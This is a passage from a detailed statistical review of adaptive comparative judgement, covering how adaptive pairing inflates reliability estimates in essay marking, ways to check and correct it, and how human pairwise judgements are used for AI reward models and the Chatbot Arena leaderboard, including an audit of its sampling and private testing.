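Each item's standard error also leaves out some uncertainty, because it is calculated as if its rivals' scores were known. When most rivals are neighbours on the scale, the distance between the top and bottom depends on many short steps, and the omitted errors accumulate across them. With ten independent steps, each uncertain by 0.5 logits, the total distance is uncertain by about 1.6 logits.

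Pollitt modelled the method on computer-adaptive tests, which give harder questions to students who are doing well and can halve the number of questions needed. Verhavert and colleagues point out that these tests avoid the problem because the difficulty of every question is known from earlier trials with several hundred students. A student who has guessed a few answers correctly then gets questions that really are hard, and the score comes back down. In adaptive comparative judgement, an essay whose score is too high by luck is compared with other essays whose scores may also be too high by luck, so the error may not be corrected.

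Enough comparisons should eventually correct the scale. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that, in their version of the model, the scores converge on the true ones under adaptive pairing as long as the software keeps choosing some pairs at random. But people use adaptive pairing to reduce the number of comparisons, so they tend to use it with small samples, where the inflation is worst.

### High reliability from random data

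In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) obtained SSR values above 0.8 from simulations with purely random data. The true reliability was zero, because repeating the exercise would have produced an unrelated ranking. An SSR of 0.8 from an adaptive exercise therefore doesn't by itself show that the judges agreed about anything.

Coin tosses are the extreme case, because real judges do better. Hamilton and Tawn simulated a more realistic case, with 100 items, a true standard deviation of 2 logits and 20 comparisons per item. They ran 1,000 simulated assessments for each combination of pairing method and distribution of quality, and tried four corrections for unbeaten items. With random pairing, all four gave roughly the right spread. With Swiss pairing, three of the four, including the common one, left strong items too high and weak items too low, so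 the scale was stretched even though the items really differed in quality.

The developers of the e-scape software also found a discrepancy in real data. Kimbell describes a study in which two panels of judges ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate, an international school qualification. The SSR was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. If 0.95 had been the true reliability and both panels had valued the same things, the correlation should also have been about 0.95. The panels may have disagreed about what makes a good essay, so inflation may not explain the whole gap. In two mathematics studies that used the same software, the SSR was around 0.9, close to the correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 between rankings.

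### The 150 English essays

In a more direct test, Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello collected the adaptive and random comparisons of 150 English essays that Benton and Gallacher later reanalysed. The adaptive software started with random pairs and gradually moved to the most informative ones.

The examiners from the adaptive exercise also compared 20 of the essays in an all-play-all design, in which every essay is compared with every other. (The final data had only 17 comparisons per essay, because one judge dropped out and Bramley and Vitello excluded another, who disagreed with the rest and averaged one second per judgement.) The choice of pairs did not depend on earlier results, so these comparisons show how far apart the 20 essays should be. Bramley and Vitello could then measure how much the adaptive exercise had stretched the scale.

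| Data | Comparisons per essay | Standard deviation of scores (logits) | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 4.65 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive pairs, corrected for stretching | 14.4 | – | 0.84 |
| Random pairs | 13.3 | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| All comparisons combined | 31.3 | 1.52 | – |

The adaptive scale was about three times as wide as the scale from the combined data. Its SSR was also higher, even though the combined data had more than twice as many comparisons per essay.

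Correcting the reliability to 0.84 is equivalent to cutting the standard deviation from 4.65 logits to about 2, if the standard errors stay the same. Even 0.84 may be slightly high. From the results for random pairs, we estimate that the essays' true standard deviation was about 1.5 logits. With that spread, perfectly matched pairs would give at most two-thirds more information than random ones, enough to raise the reliability from 0.72 to about 0.82 with 14.4 comparisons per essay. But different examiners judged the two sets of pairs, so a difference of 0.02 is only weak evidence that 0.84 is too high.

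Some of the stretching came from the treatment of unbeaten essays, for which Hamilton and Tawn think Bramley and Vitello used no adequate correction. But when Hamilton and Tawn refitted the adaptive data with the common correction, the standard deviation fell only from 4.65 to 3.76. The same correction gave 1.56 for the random pairs and 1.45 for the combined data.

Stronger evidence that adaptive pairing inflates reliability comes from the pupils' other English results. Benton and Gallacher found that these correlated slightly better with scores from random pairs than with scores from adaptive pairs. A correlation is proportional to the square root of the scores' reliability, so if the reliabilities of 0.97 for adaptive pairs and 0.72 for random pairs had both been right, the adaptive scores should have correlated about 16% better.

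| Outside measure | Random pairs | Adaptive pairs, expected at 0.97 | Adaptive pairs, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | 0.572 | 0.66 | 0.512 |
| English Literature | 0.611 | 0.71 | 0.578 |

The adaptive scores fell short by 0.15 and 0.13, each more than twice the standard error of one such correlation. If the true reliability were 0.84, the shortfalls would be about 0.11 and 0.08, which chance could more easily explain.

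In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) also report that scores from random pairs correlated slightly better than scores from adaptive pairs with the Principal Examiner's marks, both for the essay itself and for a different essay. All these differences are too small to show that adaptive pairing made the scores worse, but they make it very unlikely that adaptive pairing improved reliability from 0.72 to 0.97.

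### Pollitt's reply

In a 2015 reply to Bramley, subtitled *Valid simulation of adaptive comparative judgement*, Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations didn't resemble real judging. This matters because the inflation depends on how much the items really differ. If the true standard deviation is 3 logits, judges settle most comparisons correctly, so early results are a good guide to quality and adaptive pairing adds little false spread. On this view, random data show what can happen when judges can't tell the items apart, but are weak evidence about teachers comparing real portfolios.

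The objection is reasonable in principle, but Pollitt needed a realistic figure for the true spread, and he took it from earlier adaptive exercises. Bramley and Vitello called this circular because, they claimed, adaptive pairing had stretched the scales in those same exercises. If they are right, we can't infer the true spread from those scales, and a simulation that starts from an inflated spread will wrongly make inflation look minor.

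Only pairs chosen without regard to earlier results can settle this, and for the English essays the results from such pairs support Bramley and Vitello. Experienced examiners' judgements gave a standard deviation of 1.77 logits with random pairs and 4.65 with adaptive pairs. A simulation based on 4.65 would have greatly overstated how much the essays really varied.

The very high reliabilities reported for adaptive exercises also imply very wide scales. Whitehouse and Pollitt report 0.97 for their geography essays, from about 12 comparisons per essay. Even if every pair had been perfectly matched, the standard error would have been at least 0.57 logits, so an SSR of 0.97 requires a standard deviation of at least 3 logits. With a real spread that wide, the better of two randomly chosen essays would typically win at odds of about 17 to 1. That is unusually high agreement for short essays, especially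 as examiners' agreement on this exam paper's essay questions was known to vary. Verhavert and colleagues cite a more general claim by Pollitt that reliability reaches 0.94 or more after about 13 comparisons per item. The meta-analysis behind the 2019 rule found that, with non-adaptive pairing, 14 comparisons were enough only for 0.70.

The e-scape result has the same weakness, but there is no comparable set of random pairs to check it against. If the portfolios' true standard deviation was 1.5 logits instead of the reported almost 3, a standard error of 0.67 would give a reliability of 0.83, not 0.95. Design portfolios may well vary more than answers to one essay question, so the true reliability could be anywhere between 0.83 and 0.95.

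The developers accepted that the inflation was real, but the dispute over realistic spreads continued. Rangel-Smith and Lynch treated a standard deviation of 1.9 to 2.5 logits as typical of inexperienced judges and 6.6 as typical of experts. At 6.6, the better of two randomly chosen items would typically win at odds of more than 500 to 1, which is hard to believe for most work that needs human judgement. Bramley told Kimbell that 1.9 was realistic. Rangel-Smith and Lynch nevertheless agree with Bramley that inflation is worst in early rounds, with inexpert judges, and when items vary little in quality.

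### Whether the saving is worth it

Verhavert and colleagues note that adaptive pairing may be less of a problem when people need only a ranking, because the items stay in the same order if the scale stretches evenly. But someone who relies on the inflated SSR could still stop judging too soon. Stretching does more harm when people use the scores themselves, because it moves good items too far up and weak items too far down. A teacher might conclude from the scores that one pupil is far ahead of another when the two are nearly level.

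Bramley asked Kimbell whether adaptivity is worth it. For a batch like the English essays, adaptive pairing might save at most about a third of the comparisons, but we could no longer take the SSR at face value. I would therefore use random pairs by default. Adaptive pairing makes more sense when judge time is very expensive, the items clearly vary a lot, and we can check the result another way. It is also reasonable when only the best few items matter.

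Some platforms moved away from adaptive pairing after Bramley's results. According to Hamilton and Tawn, Digital Assess, which ran the e-scape software, made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. Adaptive pairing is still used, including in software that has language models compare texts. The documentation for one such package, pairwiseLLM, describes in *within set adaptive design* using some comparisons for broad links across the scale as well as some for close pairs. The broad comparisons can lower the score of an item that was rated too high because of lucky wins.

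## Checking reliability and limiting the inflation

Analysts compute the SSR of an adaptive exercise from scores whose spread the pairing may have exaggerated, so they can't use the SSR to check those scores. They need a second set of results that the first did not influence, and some idea of how closely the two should agree.

### What the SSR measures with random pairs

With random pairs, the SSR roughly predicts how well a scale would correlate with one from a similar group of judges making the same number of comparisons. Verhavert and colleagues tested this in their 2017 study by splitting the judges in each of 27 datasets into two groups, in every possible way or in 1,000 ways if more were possible. They compared the SSR of one group's scale with the correlation between the two groups' scales. The SSR was up to about 0.3 too high or too low, with no clear bias in either direction.

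These groups were not fully independent, because the software took both groups' comparisons into account to avoid repeating pairs. In five of the assessments, though, separate groups had judged the same work, and the SSR could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.15 below the correlation between groups to 0.3 above it. Some of the groups differed in expertise, such as professors and students, which probably lowered the correlations. Even so, an SSR of 0.80 from random pairs is compatible with a correlation of 0.50 to 0.95 with another group's scale.

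The SSR is more accurate when every judge applies the same standard. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* simulated this case without adaptive pairing. The standard errors became accurate within 25 comparisons per item, and the SSR was usually slightly below the true reliability, which is safer than being above it. The SSR can still be too high if judges disagree about what is good or if the true variance is below 1.

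### Splitting the judges

Split-half reliability takes the least extra work to check because it reuses existing judgements. Analysts should divide the judges, not the judgements, since a judge who appears in both halves brings the same quirks to both. They should also average over many random splits, because a single split can give a high correlation by chance. Each half has only half the comparisons, so the Spearman-Brown formula adjusts the correlation to give the reliability of the whole exercise. For example, a correlation of 0.67 between halves implies a reliability of 0.80.

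This check can fail after adaptive pairing, because the software chose each half's pairs using results from both halves. Suppose all the essays are equally good and coin tosses decide every comparison. Each essay starts with four random comparisons, two from each half of the judges. The software then puts the essays with the most wins in a top group and the rest in a bottom group, and from then on pairs essays only within each group.

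In the opening comparisons between essays that ended up in the top group and essays that ended up in the bottom group, the top-group essay won about 83% of the time, because essays got into the top group by winning. This is true in both halves of the data, so each half will put the top group roughly 1.6 logits above the bottom one. The scales from the two halves will therefore correlate even though no essay is better than any other.

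To limit the inflation, the analyst splits the judges into two halves before they start. Each half works in a separate session, and the software chooses each session's pairs using only that session's results. The analyst correlates the two resulting scales, then pools all the comparisons for the final scores. This takes no extra judgements, although the software has less data for choosing each pair.

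The strength of some of the newest evidence depends on when the judges were split. *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, an article from RM Compare, the platform that now runs the e-scape software, argues that the platform's high SSRs are real because Wang and Zheng found strong split-half reliability in work on spoken language. That result is weak evidence if they split the judges after a shared adaptive session. Wang and Zheng also found close agreement with experts' rubric-based judgements, which is more convincing because adaptive pairing could not have produced it.

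### A second team

A stronger check is to have two teams judge the same work in separate sessions, as Bramley suggested in 2015. An essay's lucky wins with one team then don't affect which essays it is paired with in the other team's session.

The two mathematics studies and the International Baccalaureate study that Kimbell describes all used this check. The correlations between teams nearly matched the SSR in mathematics, but the International Baccalaureate essays had an SSR of 0.95 and a correlation of only 0.64.

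If the scores follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.95 means that about 84% of the essays in one team's top quarter are also in the other's. With a correlation of 0.64, only about 56% are.

The gap of 0.31 is about the largest that Verhavert and colleagues considered plausible with random pairs, so disagreement between the teams could explain most of it. If each team also judged some random pairs, researchers could estimate how much of the gap came from each cause. Either way, someone who relied on the SSR would have been overconfident.

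If each of 200 items is compared 20 times, repeating the full exercise with a second team takes another 2,000 judgements. Having the second team judge a random 50 of the items takes only 500 and would measure a correlation of 0.8 to within about 0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.95 from 0.64.

### An outside measure

Agreement between teams doesn't show that a scale is valid. A correlation with an outside measure can help to show it, and takes little work to check when the measure already exists, but researchers seldom have a good one. In *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), Ofqual researchers note that comparative judgement has given reliable and replicable results when used to link exam standards, but that few studies have tested its accuracy. They compare its results with those of statistical equating, which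 can link two exams through shared questions or shared students.

An outside measure also has errors. Egelandsdal and Færstad compared adaptive rankings of law papers with the papers' ordinary grades, but a single examiner had given each grade, with a second look mainly at weak or borderline papers. A mismatch therefore didn't by itself show which method was wrong.

### Making the pairing less adaptive

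The simplest way to limit the inflation is to stop the software from choosing very close pairs. Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated each setup 40 times, for 40 rounds, with each item compared about once per round. They advised keeping the two items in a pair at least 1.5 logits apart and judging for at least 15 rounds before trusting the SSR. With a minimum gap of 2.5 logits, they considered 12 rounds enough.

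Bramley told Kimbell that the 1.5-logit gap was sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would then be needed to remove the inflation.

A wider gap makes each comparison less informative, so this remedy loses much of the saving that adaptive pairing was meant to provide. The last column of the table shows how much the items must vary for pairs at each gap to be more informative than random pairs.

| Gap in logits | Chance the better item wins | Information | Standard deviation needed to beat random pairs |
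|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (original e-scape target) | 66% | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.07 | 3.9 |

For a batch like the 150 English essays, whose true standard deviation was about 1.5 logits, pairs 1.5 logits apart are no more informative than random ones. Pairs 2.5 logits apart are much worse. (If the early scores are stretched, the real gaps will be smaller than the software estimates, and the pairs somewhat more informative.)

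Rangel-Smith and Lynch's results suggest a small saving too. With a standard deviation of 1.9 logits and a 1.5-logit gap, they found an SSR of 0.87 after 12 rounds, 0.89 after 15 and just over 0.9 after 20. For random pairs with the same spread, the planning formula gives 0.85, 0.87 and 0.90. Since the formula slightly overestimates reliability, adaptive pairing might save three to five rounds.

Bramley doubts that adaptivity is worth it. Kimbell, who led the project that created the method, replies that it is a matter of degree, and that a good algorithm can keep the efficiency while controlling the early bias. That makes sense for batches that vary widely, but for more typical ones, a level of adaptivity low enough to be safe leaves little of the efficiency.

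RM Education, which bought the e-scape software, has adopted Rangel-Smith and Lynch's advice in RM Compare. Yet the company also tells users to plan for around ten comparisons per item, watch the SSR during judging, and add more comparisons only if it is below their target, which should be 0.8 when the stakes are high. Ten is fewer than either of Rangel-Smith and Lynch's minimums. The number appears to come from the meta-analysis by Kinnear and colleagues, but they meant ten judgements per item, which gives each item 20 comparisons because every judgement involves two items. They also based their guidance on sessions without adaptive pairing.

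Stopping when the SSR reaches a target creates a further bias. The SSR fluctuates as results come in, so judging will tend to stop when the SSR happens to be too high. Fixing the number of comparisons in advance is safer.

### Pairing new items with a reference set

Bramley also suggested comparing new items with a reference set of items that judges have already placed on a scale, with fixed scores. The reference items work like the pre-tested questions in a computer-adaptive test, so if luck has raised an essay's score, the score soon comes back down.

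Verhavert and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. Judges build the reference set using near-random pairs, and the software fixes its scores.
2. The software pairs each new item with a randomly chosen reference item from near the middle of the scale.
3. It estimates the new item's score and picks the reference item that would give the most information, usually the one with the closest score.
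4. It repeats the previous step until the new item's score is precise enough or the item reaches a maximum number of comparisons.

In the trial, 15 examiners compared 160 International Baccalaureate economics essays about 30 times each, which gave an SSR of 0.91. Verhavert and colleagues removed 20 essays spread evenly across the ranking. Ten of the examiners then placed those essays back on the scale, comparing each one ten times with essays from the remaining 140. They did this four times, using reference scores from different stages of the original judging.

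| Comparisons per reference essay | SSR of reference set | Standard deviation of the 20 essays (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 3.26 |
| 13 | 0.80 | 2.88 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 2.23 |

In the original exercise, the 20 essays had a standard deviation of 2.15, so the best reference set stretched the scale very little. The weaker sets stretched it a lot because their own scores were too spread out, and this error carried over to the new scores. Verhavert and colleagues recommend a reference SSR of at least 0.80, since accuracy hardly improved above that level. But at 0.80 the spread was still about a third too wide, so 0.90 would be a better minimum if people will use the scores themselves. The examiners had seen the essays before, and each version ran only once.

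In 1,000 simulated runs with perfectly accurate reference scores, the method caused no stretching. After 20 comparisons per new item, the average estimated reliability was 0.93, compared with 0.77 for near-random pairing.

Counting comparisons per new item makes the method look more efficient than it is, because each judgement gives information about only one new item instead of the two in an ordinary exercise. A perfectly matched reference pair gives 0.25 units of information about the new item. A random pair from a batch with a standard deviation of 2 logits gives about 0.12 units on each of two items, or 0.24 in total. At that spread, the two methods therefore need about the same number of judgements for the same information, and random pairing needs fewer for narrower batches. Building the reference set in the trial took another 2,400 judgements.

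Judges may recover some of that time if they know the reference items well enough not to reread them. The stronger reason to use a reference set is that judges can add new work, such as each year's essays, to an existing scale without changing it.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Hamilton and Tawn show that some of the stretching depends on how the software turns wins into scores. They refitted the data from the 150 English essays with several corrections that all pull extreme scores towards the middle. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores in logits.

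| Correction | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Firth's method, a general correction for small samples | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Common correction, based on share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary results against one average item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Imaginary results against every item, weaker version | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
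| Imaginary results against every item, stronger version | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The choice of correction makes little difference with random pairs but a very large one with adaptive pairs. The common correction does poorly because it uses only the share of comparisons that an item won. A strong essay compared only with other strong essays might win 10 out of 20, and the common correction leaves that record unchanged, however high the essay's score has become.

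The most effective correction adds a tiny fraction of a win and of a loss against every other item. These fractions total 0.3 wins and 0.3 losses per item in the weaker version, and 0.5 of each in the stronger one. Since many of the added losses are to weak rivals, they lower a strong essay's score even if it has won and lost equally often in real comparisons. The stronger version brought the spread of the adaptive scale close to the spread from all the comparisons, but it narrowed the random scale too much. Without the other data for comparison, an analyst would not have known which version to use.

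Hamilton and Tawn therefore propose estimating the stretching by simulation. Their method treats the fitted scores as true and simulates the whole exercise many times, with the same first-round pairs and the same rule for choosing later ones. If an essay with a score of 3.0 averages 3.6 in the simulations, the procedure has added about 0.6, so the corrected score is 2.4.

They tested this on 100 simulated exercises for each combination of pairing method and quality distribution, using 40 further simulations to correct each exercise. The bias fell almost to zero, even with Swiss pairing and whichever correction they started from. The method also gives an uncertainty range for each score. It does not resolve disagreements between judges, because the simulated judges all share one scale. It also adds no evidence about which essay is better, so we should expect predictive value to change little.

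Bayesian methods address the problem with a prior, an assumption about how much the items are likely to differ. Two of the corrections in the table are equivalent to such priors. If an essay wins all three of its comparisons against average rivals, the common correction gives it a score of 2.2 logits. With a prior standard deviation of 1.5 logits, its most likely score is about 1.4, because the prior makes a lucky average essay more plausible than an outstanding one. With a prior standard deviation of 3 logits, the most likely score is about 2.4.

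If the prior matches the real spread and the model is right, adaptive pairing does not stretch the scores on average. For identical items, the correct prior has no spread, and every score stays at zero however the coin tosses land. But nobody knows the real spread beforehand. An estimate from earlier adaptive exercises may already be inflated, as with Pollitt's simulations, so random pairs from the same batch are a safer source.

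### What to disclose about an adaptive exercise

Hamilton and Tawn could not apply their simulation method to the English essays because details of the pairing algorithm were unavailable. They also complain that researchers using comparative judgement rarely report which correction they used, and ask them to publish their code and anonymised comparisons. Without this information, nobody else can work out how much adaptive pairing has stretched the scale.

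A report of an adaptive exercise should therefore give the pairing rule, including the number of random opening rounds and any minimum gap. It should state the number of comparisons per item and whether the researchers fixed it in advance or stopped when the SSR was high enough. Egelandsdal and Færstad clearly report the platform and the preset 90 comparisons each examiner made, about 15 per paper. The report should also name the estimation method and its settings, since for the English essays that choice alone changed the standard deviation from 4.60 to 1.43.

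Finally, readers need a reliability figure from judges whose results did not influence which pairs the others saw. A team can report all of this in a few lines. For example, it might write that 16 judges compared 200 essays 20 times each, a number fixed in advance, with five rounds of random pairs followed by pairs at least 1.5 logits apart. It would add that it fitted a Bradley–Terry model with the weaker imaginary-results correction, and that a second team scored a random 50 of the essays using random pairs, with scores that correlated 0.78 with its own.

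## Human raters comparing and scoring AI output

The school trials used experienced examiners and mostly short pieces of pupils' work. Raters of AI output range from professional translators to anonymous website visitors. Researchers who have tried both methods on AI output have still reached the main finding of the school trials, that raters agree with one another about as well when they score as when they compare.

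### Why AI training adopted comparisons

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements of their answers. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between outputs to train a reward model, a program that predicts human judgements, and then trained an AI system to earn high rewards from it. Other teams later did the same for summaries and for general instructions. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, give the usual reason for collecting comparisons. It is hard to score a Shakespearean poem about roses and a lake, but easier to say which of two such poems is better.

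*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) points out that the well-known work on summaries and language models had promoted pairwise feedback without evaluating its reliability.

### Scoring and comparing the same output

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports an early test of scoring and pairwise comparison on machine translations from German into English. Sixteen university students scored 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Agreement among students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.231 for scores and 0.239 for comparisons. Rescaling each student's scores to remove differences in severity raised alpha for scores to 0.282.

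The students who compared translations were more consistent when they judged the same ones twice (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few students the difference could easily be due to chance.

Scores were also more useful than comparisons for training. A reward model trained on scores improved the translation system by 1.1 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while one trained on comparisons improved it by 0.8. The gap was about the same when Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the students' judgements with simulated ones calculated from the reference translations. The comparisons therefore probably did worse because each choice provides less information than a score, not because the students chose unreliably.

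Professional translators gave similar results. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three translators judge each text in three ways. The translators marked every error in one translation at a time, did the same for two translations side by side, or said which of two was better. To compare agreement across the three methods, Song and colleagues converted the error scores into choices of the better translation. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

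| Languages | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only | Side by side, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.238 | 0.251 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.240 | 0.359 |

Choosing alone barely raised agreement, and Song and colleagues do not consider the gains for expert raters significant. The translators had judged single translations a year before the other two tasks, so their habits may have changed. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing cost about a third less, and it ranked nine of the ten pairs of translation systems in the same order as the other methods.

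In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid of pairwise comparison and absolute grading. Professional translators saw up to four translations on one screen, marked the errors in each and scored it from 0 to 100. When they saw three at once instead of one, the time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points.

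The translators also marked fewer errors with more than one translation on screen, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, which accounts for more than half of the time saved. They may have skipped trivial errors or missed real ones. Clearer instructions helped almost as much as the extra translations. In a smaller trial, Zouhar and colleagues kept one translation per screen but rewrote the guidelines and described what each range of scores meant. The average difference between translators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points.

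The best-matched data for chatbot answers come from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators scored the helpfulness of two answers on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer, so comparisons can separate answers that a coarse scale leaves tied.

Even so, the two kinds of data were about equally good for training. Wang and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one answer is known to be better:

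| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices only | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

Recording the strength of each preference recovered most of what was lost by recording only which answer was preferred. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly reports that people preferred the output of models trained on feedback that included strength of preference.

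### When scores and choices conflict

Bansal and colleagues collected human scores and human choices for 500 pairs of chatbot answers, and the two methods agreed on only 40.6% of the pairs. But just 14.2% were reversals, in which one answer had the higher score and the other won the comparison. In the remaining 45%, one method gave a tie and the other did not.

People who all use the same method disagree about as often as scores and choices do. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same measure, scores and choices agreed 63.1% of the time, so much of the conflict between them may be ordinary inconsistency.

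Raters sometimes disagree even with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

The choice between scoring and comparing can still affect which system looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on pairwise choices, both from a language model, and used each to pick a chatbot's best answers. They then measured how much each raised the chatbot's win rate against a fixed rival. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers, the gains were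 about 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same method may therefore overestimate the improvement.

### How the task differs from judging essays

In a school trial, each essay typically appears in ten or more comparisons, but an AI answer often appears in only one pair, which one to three people judge. For example, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on AI agents for dementia care, used three raters for each of 400 pairs. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) used two for each pair of long research reports. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right only 78% of the time. That accuracy is poor for grading one answer, but it can be enough to train a model or rank two systems, because independent errors average out over thousands of pairs.

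AI answers also come in small sets, one for each prompt, and raters compare answers only within a set. An answer's score therefore has meaning only relative to other answers to the same prompt. In a school trial, by contrast, all pupils answer the same question, so comparisons can place their essays on one scale. Because each AI model answers many prompts, analysts usually score the models instead of individual answers.

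Most of the evidence comes from short texts. The passages in Song and colleagues' study averaged 32 words for one language pair and 72 for the other, and in both side-by-side tasks the translators agreed most on the shortest passages. Comparing also loses some of its speed advantage over scoring when the output is long, as it does with long essays.

The biggest difference in scalable oversight is that raters may know less than the system they are judging. The translators in these studies could check the translations, so the results are weak evidence about raters who cannot check the work. Even experts don't always agree. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts who scored AI emotional support agreed well on one criterion (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on another (0.40).

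A rater who cannot check an answer's substance has to rely on visible features, such as length, confident tone or neat layout. Other raters see the same features, so they are likely to make similar mistakes.

### How a public leaderboard turns votes into ranks

The best-known leaderboard built from human votes is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024. They chose comparisons because it is hard to get so many people to apply one rubric consistently. They also could not have adjusted scores for how harshly each person graded, because users cast fewer than three votes each on average.

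Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours the pairs whose win rates another vote would pin down most. The chance of showing a pair is proportional to

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on that pair so far and V measures how variable the results are. If two pairs are equally variable, one with 100 votes is about 30 times as likely to come up next as one with 1,000. More recently, Arena (2026) has described its sampling as typically uniform, with extra votes for new and leading models.

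To correct for uneven sampling, Arena weights each vote by 1 divided by the probability of showing that pair. If one pair appears in 10% of battles and another in 1%, each vote on the second pair counts ten times as much. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the weighted votes to get the scores we would expect if every pair appeared equally often. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, weighting would not change what the scores estimate. Weighting matters because an AI model may do better against some opponents than its overall score predicts.

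Chiang and colleagues calculate the confidence intervals with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately right. The scale uses points instead of logits, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. A gap of 10 points therefore means that the better model wins only 51.4% of the time. Distinguishing that from a tie with 95% confidence would take about 4,600 direct votes.

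Arena also reports a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) applied a stricter method to a public set of about 140,000 votes. This method is designed to make all the ranges correct at once. Its ranges matched Arena's for about half the models and were wider for the others.

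First place can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another that was practically tied with it.

### Whether uneven sampling has distorted the ranking

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on about two million battles. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They found that in early 2025 the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with a peak of 3.3% for the company Reka.

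Uneven sampling probably does little harm to the scores by itself. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) tested weighting like Arena's under four sampling policies, and the 90% intervals contained the true differences about 90% of the time. However, every policy picked a pair completely at random at least a tenth of the time. Weighting can't make up for missing votes, so Arena's claim that its scores stay unbiased under any sampling probabilities is false if some pairs have no chance of appearing.

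Singh and colleagues have stronger evidence that private testing distorts scores. Meta tested 27 private models on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. If the scores of 27 identical versions each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average.

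To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, and that any company may test private versions. The first point is correct, but choosing the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upward. Weighting cannot remove this bias, although votes collected after release should reduce it. The size of the gain in practice is unclear. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 versions gains about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 gains about 50.

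Removing models can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, while the official list of retired models had only 47. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena removes early keeps a score based on old prompts, even if it would do better or worse on new ones. Arena now says it publishes a list of all retired models.

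Frequent sampling also has an indirect effect, because it gives a company more of the prompts that visitors write. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training set from 0% to 70%, its win rate on Arena-style prompts, as judged by a language model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. But its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that votes between two near-copies of a model are more one-sided than the models' scores predict. Checks on timing gave no sign that heavy sampling of newly launched models caused this.

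Outsiders also cannot use Arena's public data to test whether separate groups of voters would produce the same ranking, because the data do not identify voters and one person may have cast many of the votes.

### When raters share an error

Suppose answer A is longer than answer B but worse, and 70% of raters prefer A. The Bradley–Terry model will put A about 0.85 logits above B, since the odds are 7 to 3. The table shows what happens as we collect more votes.

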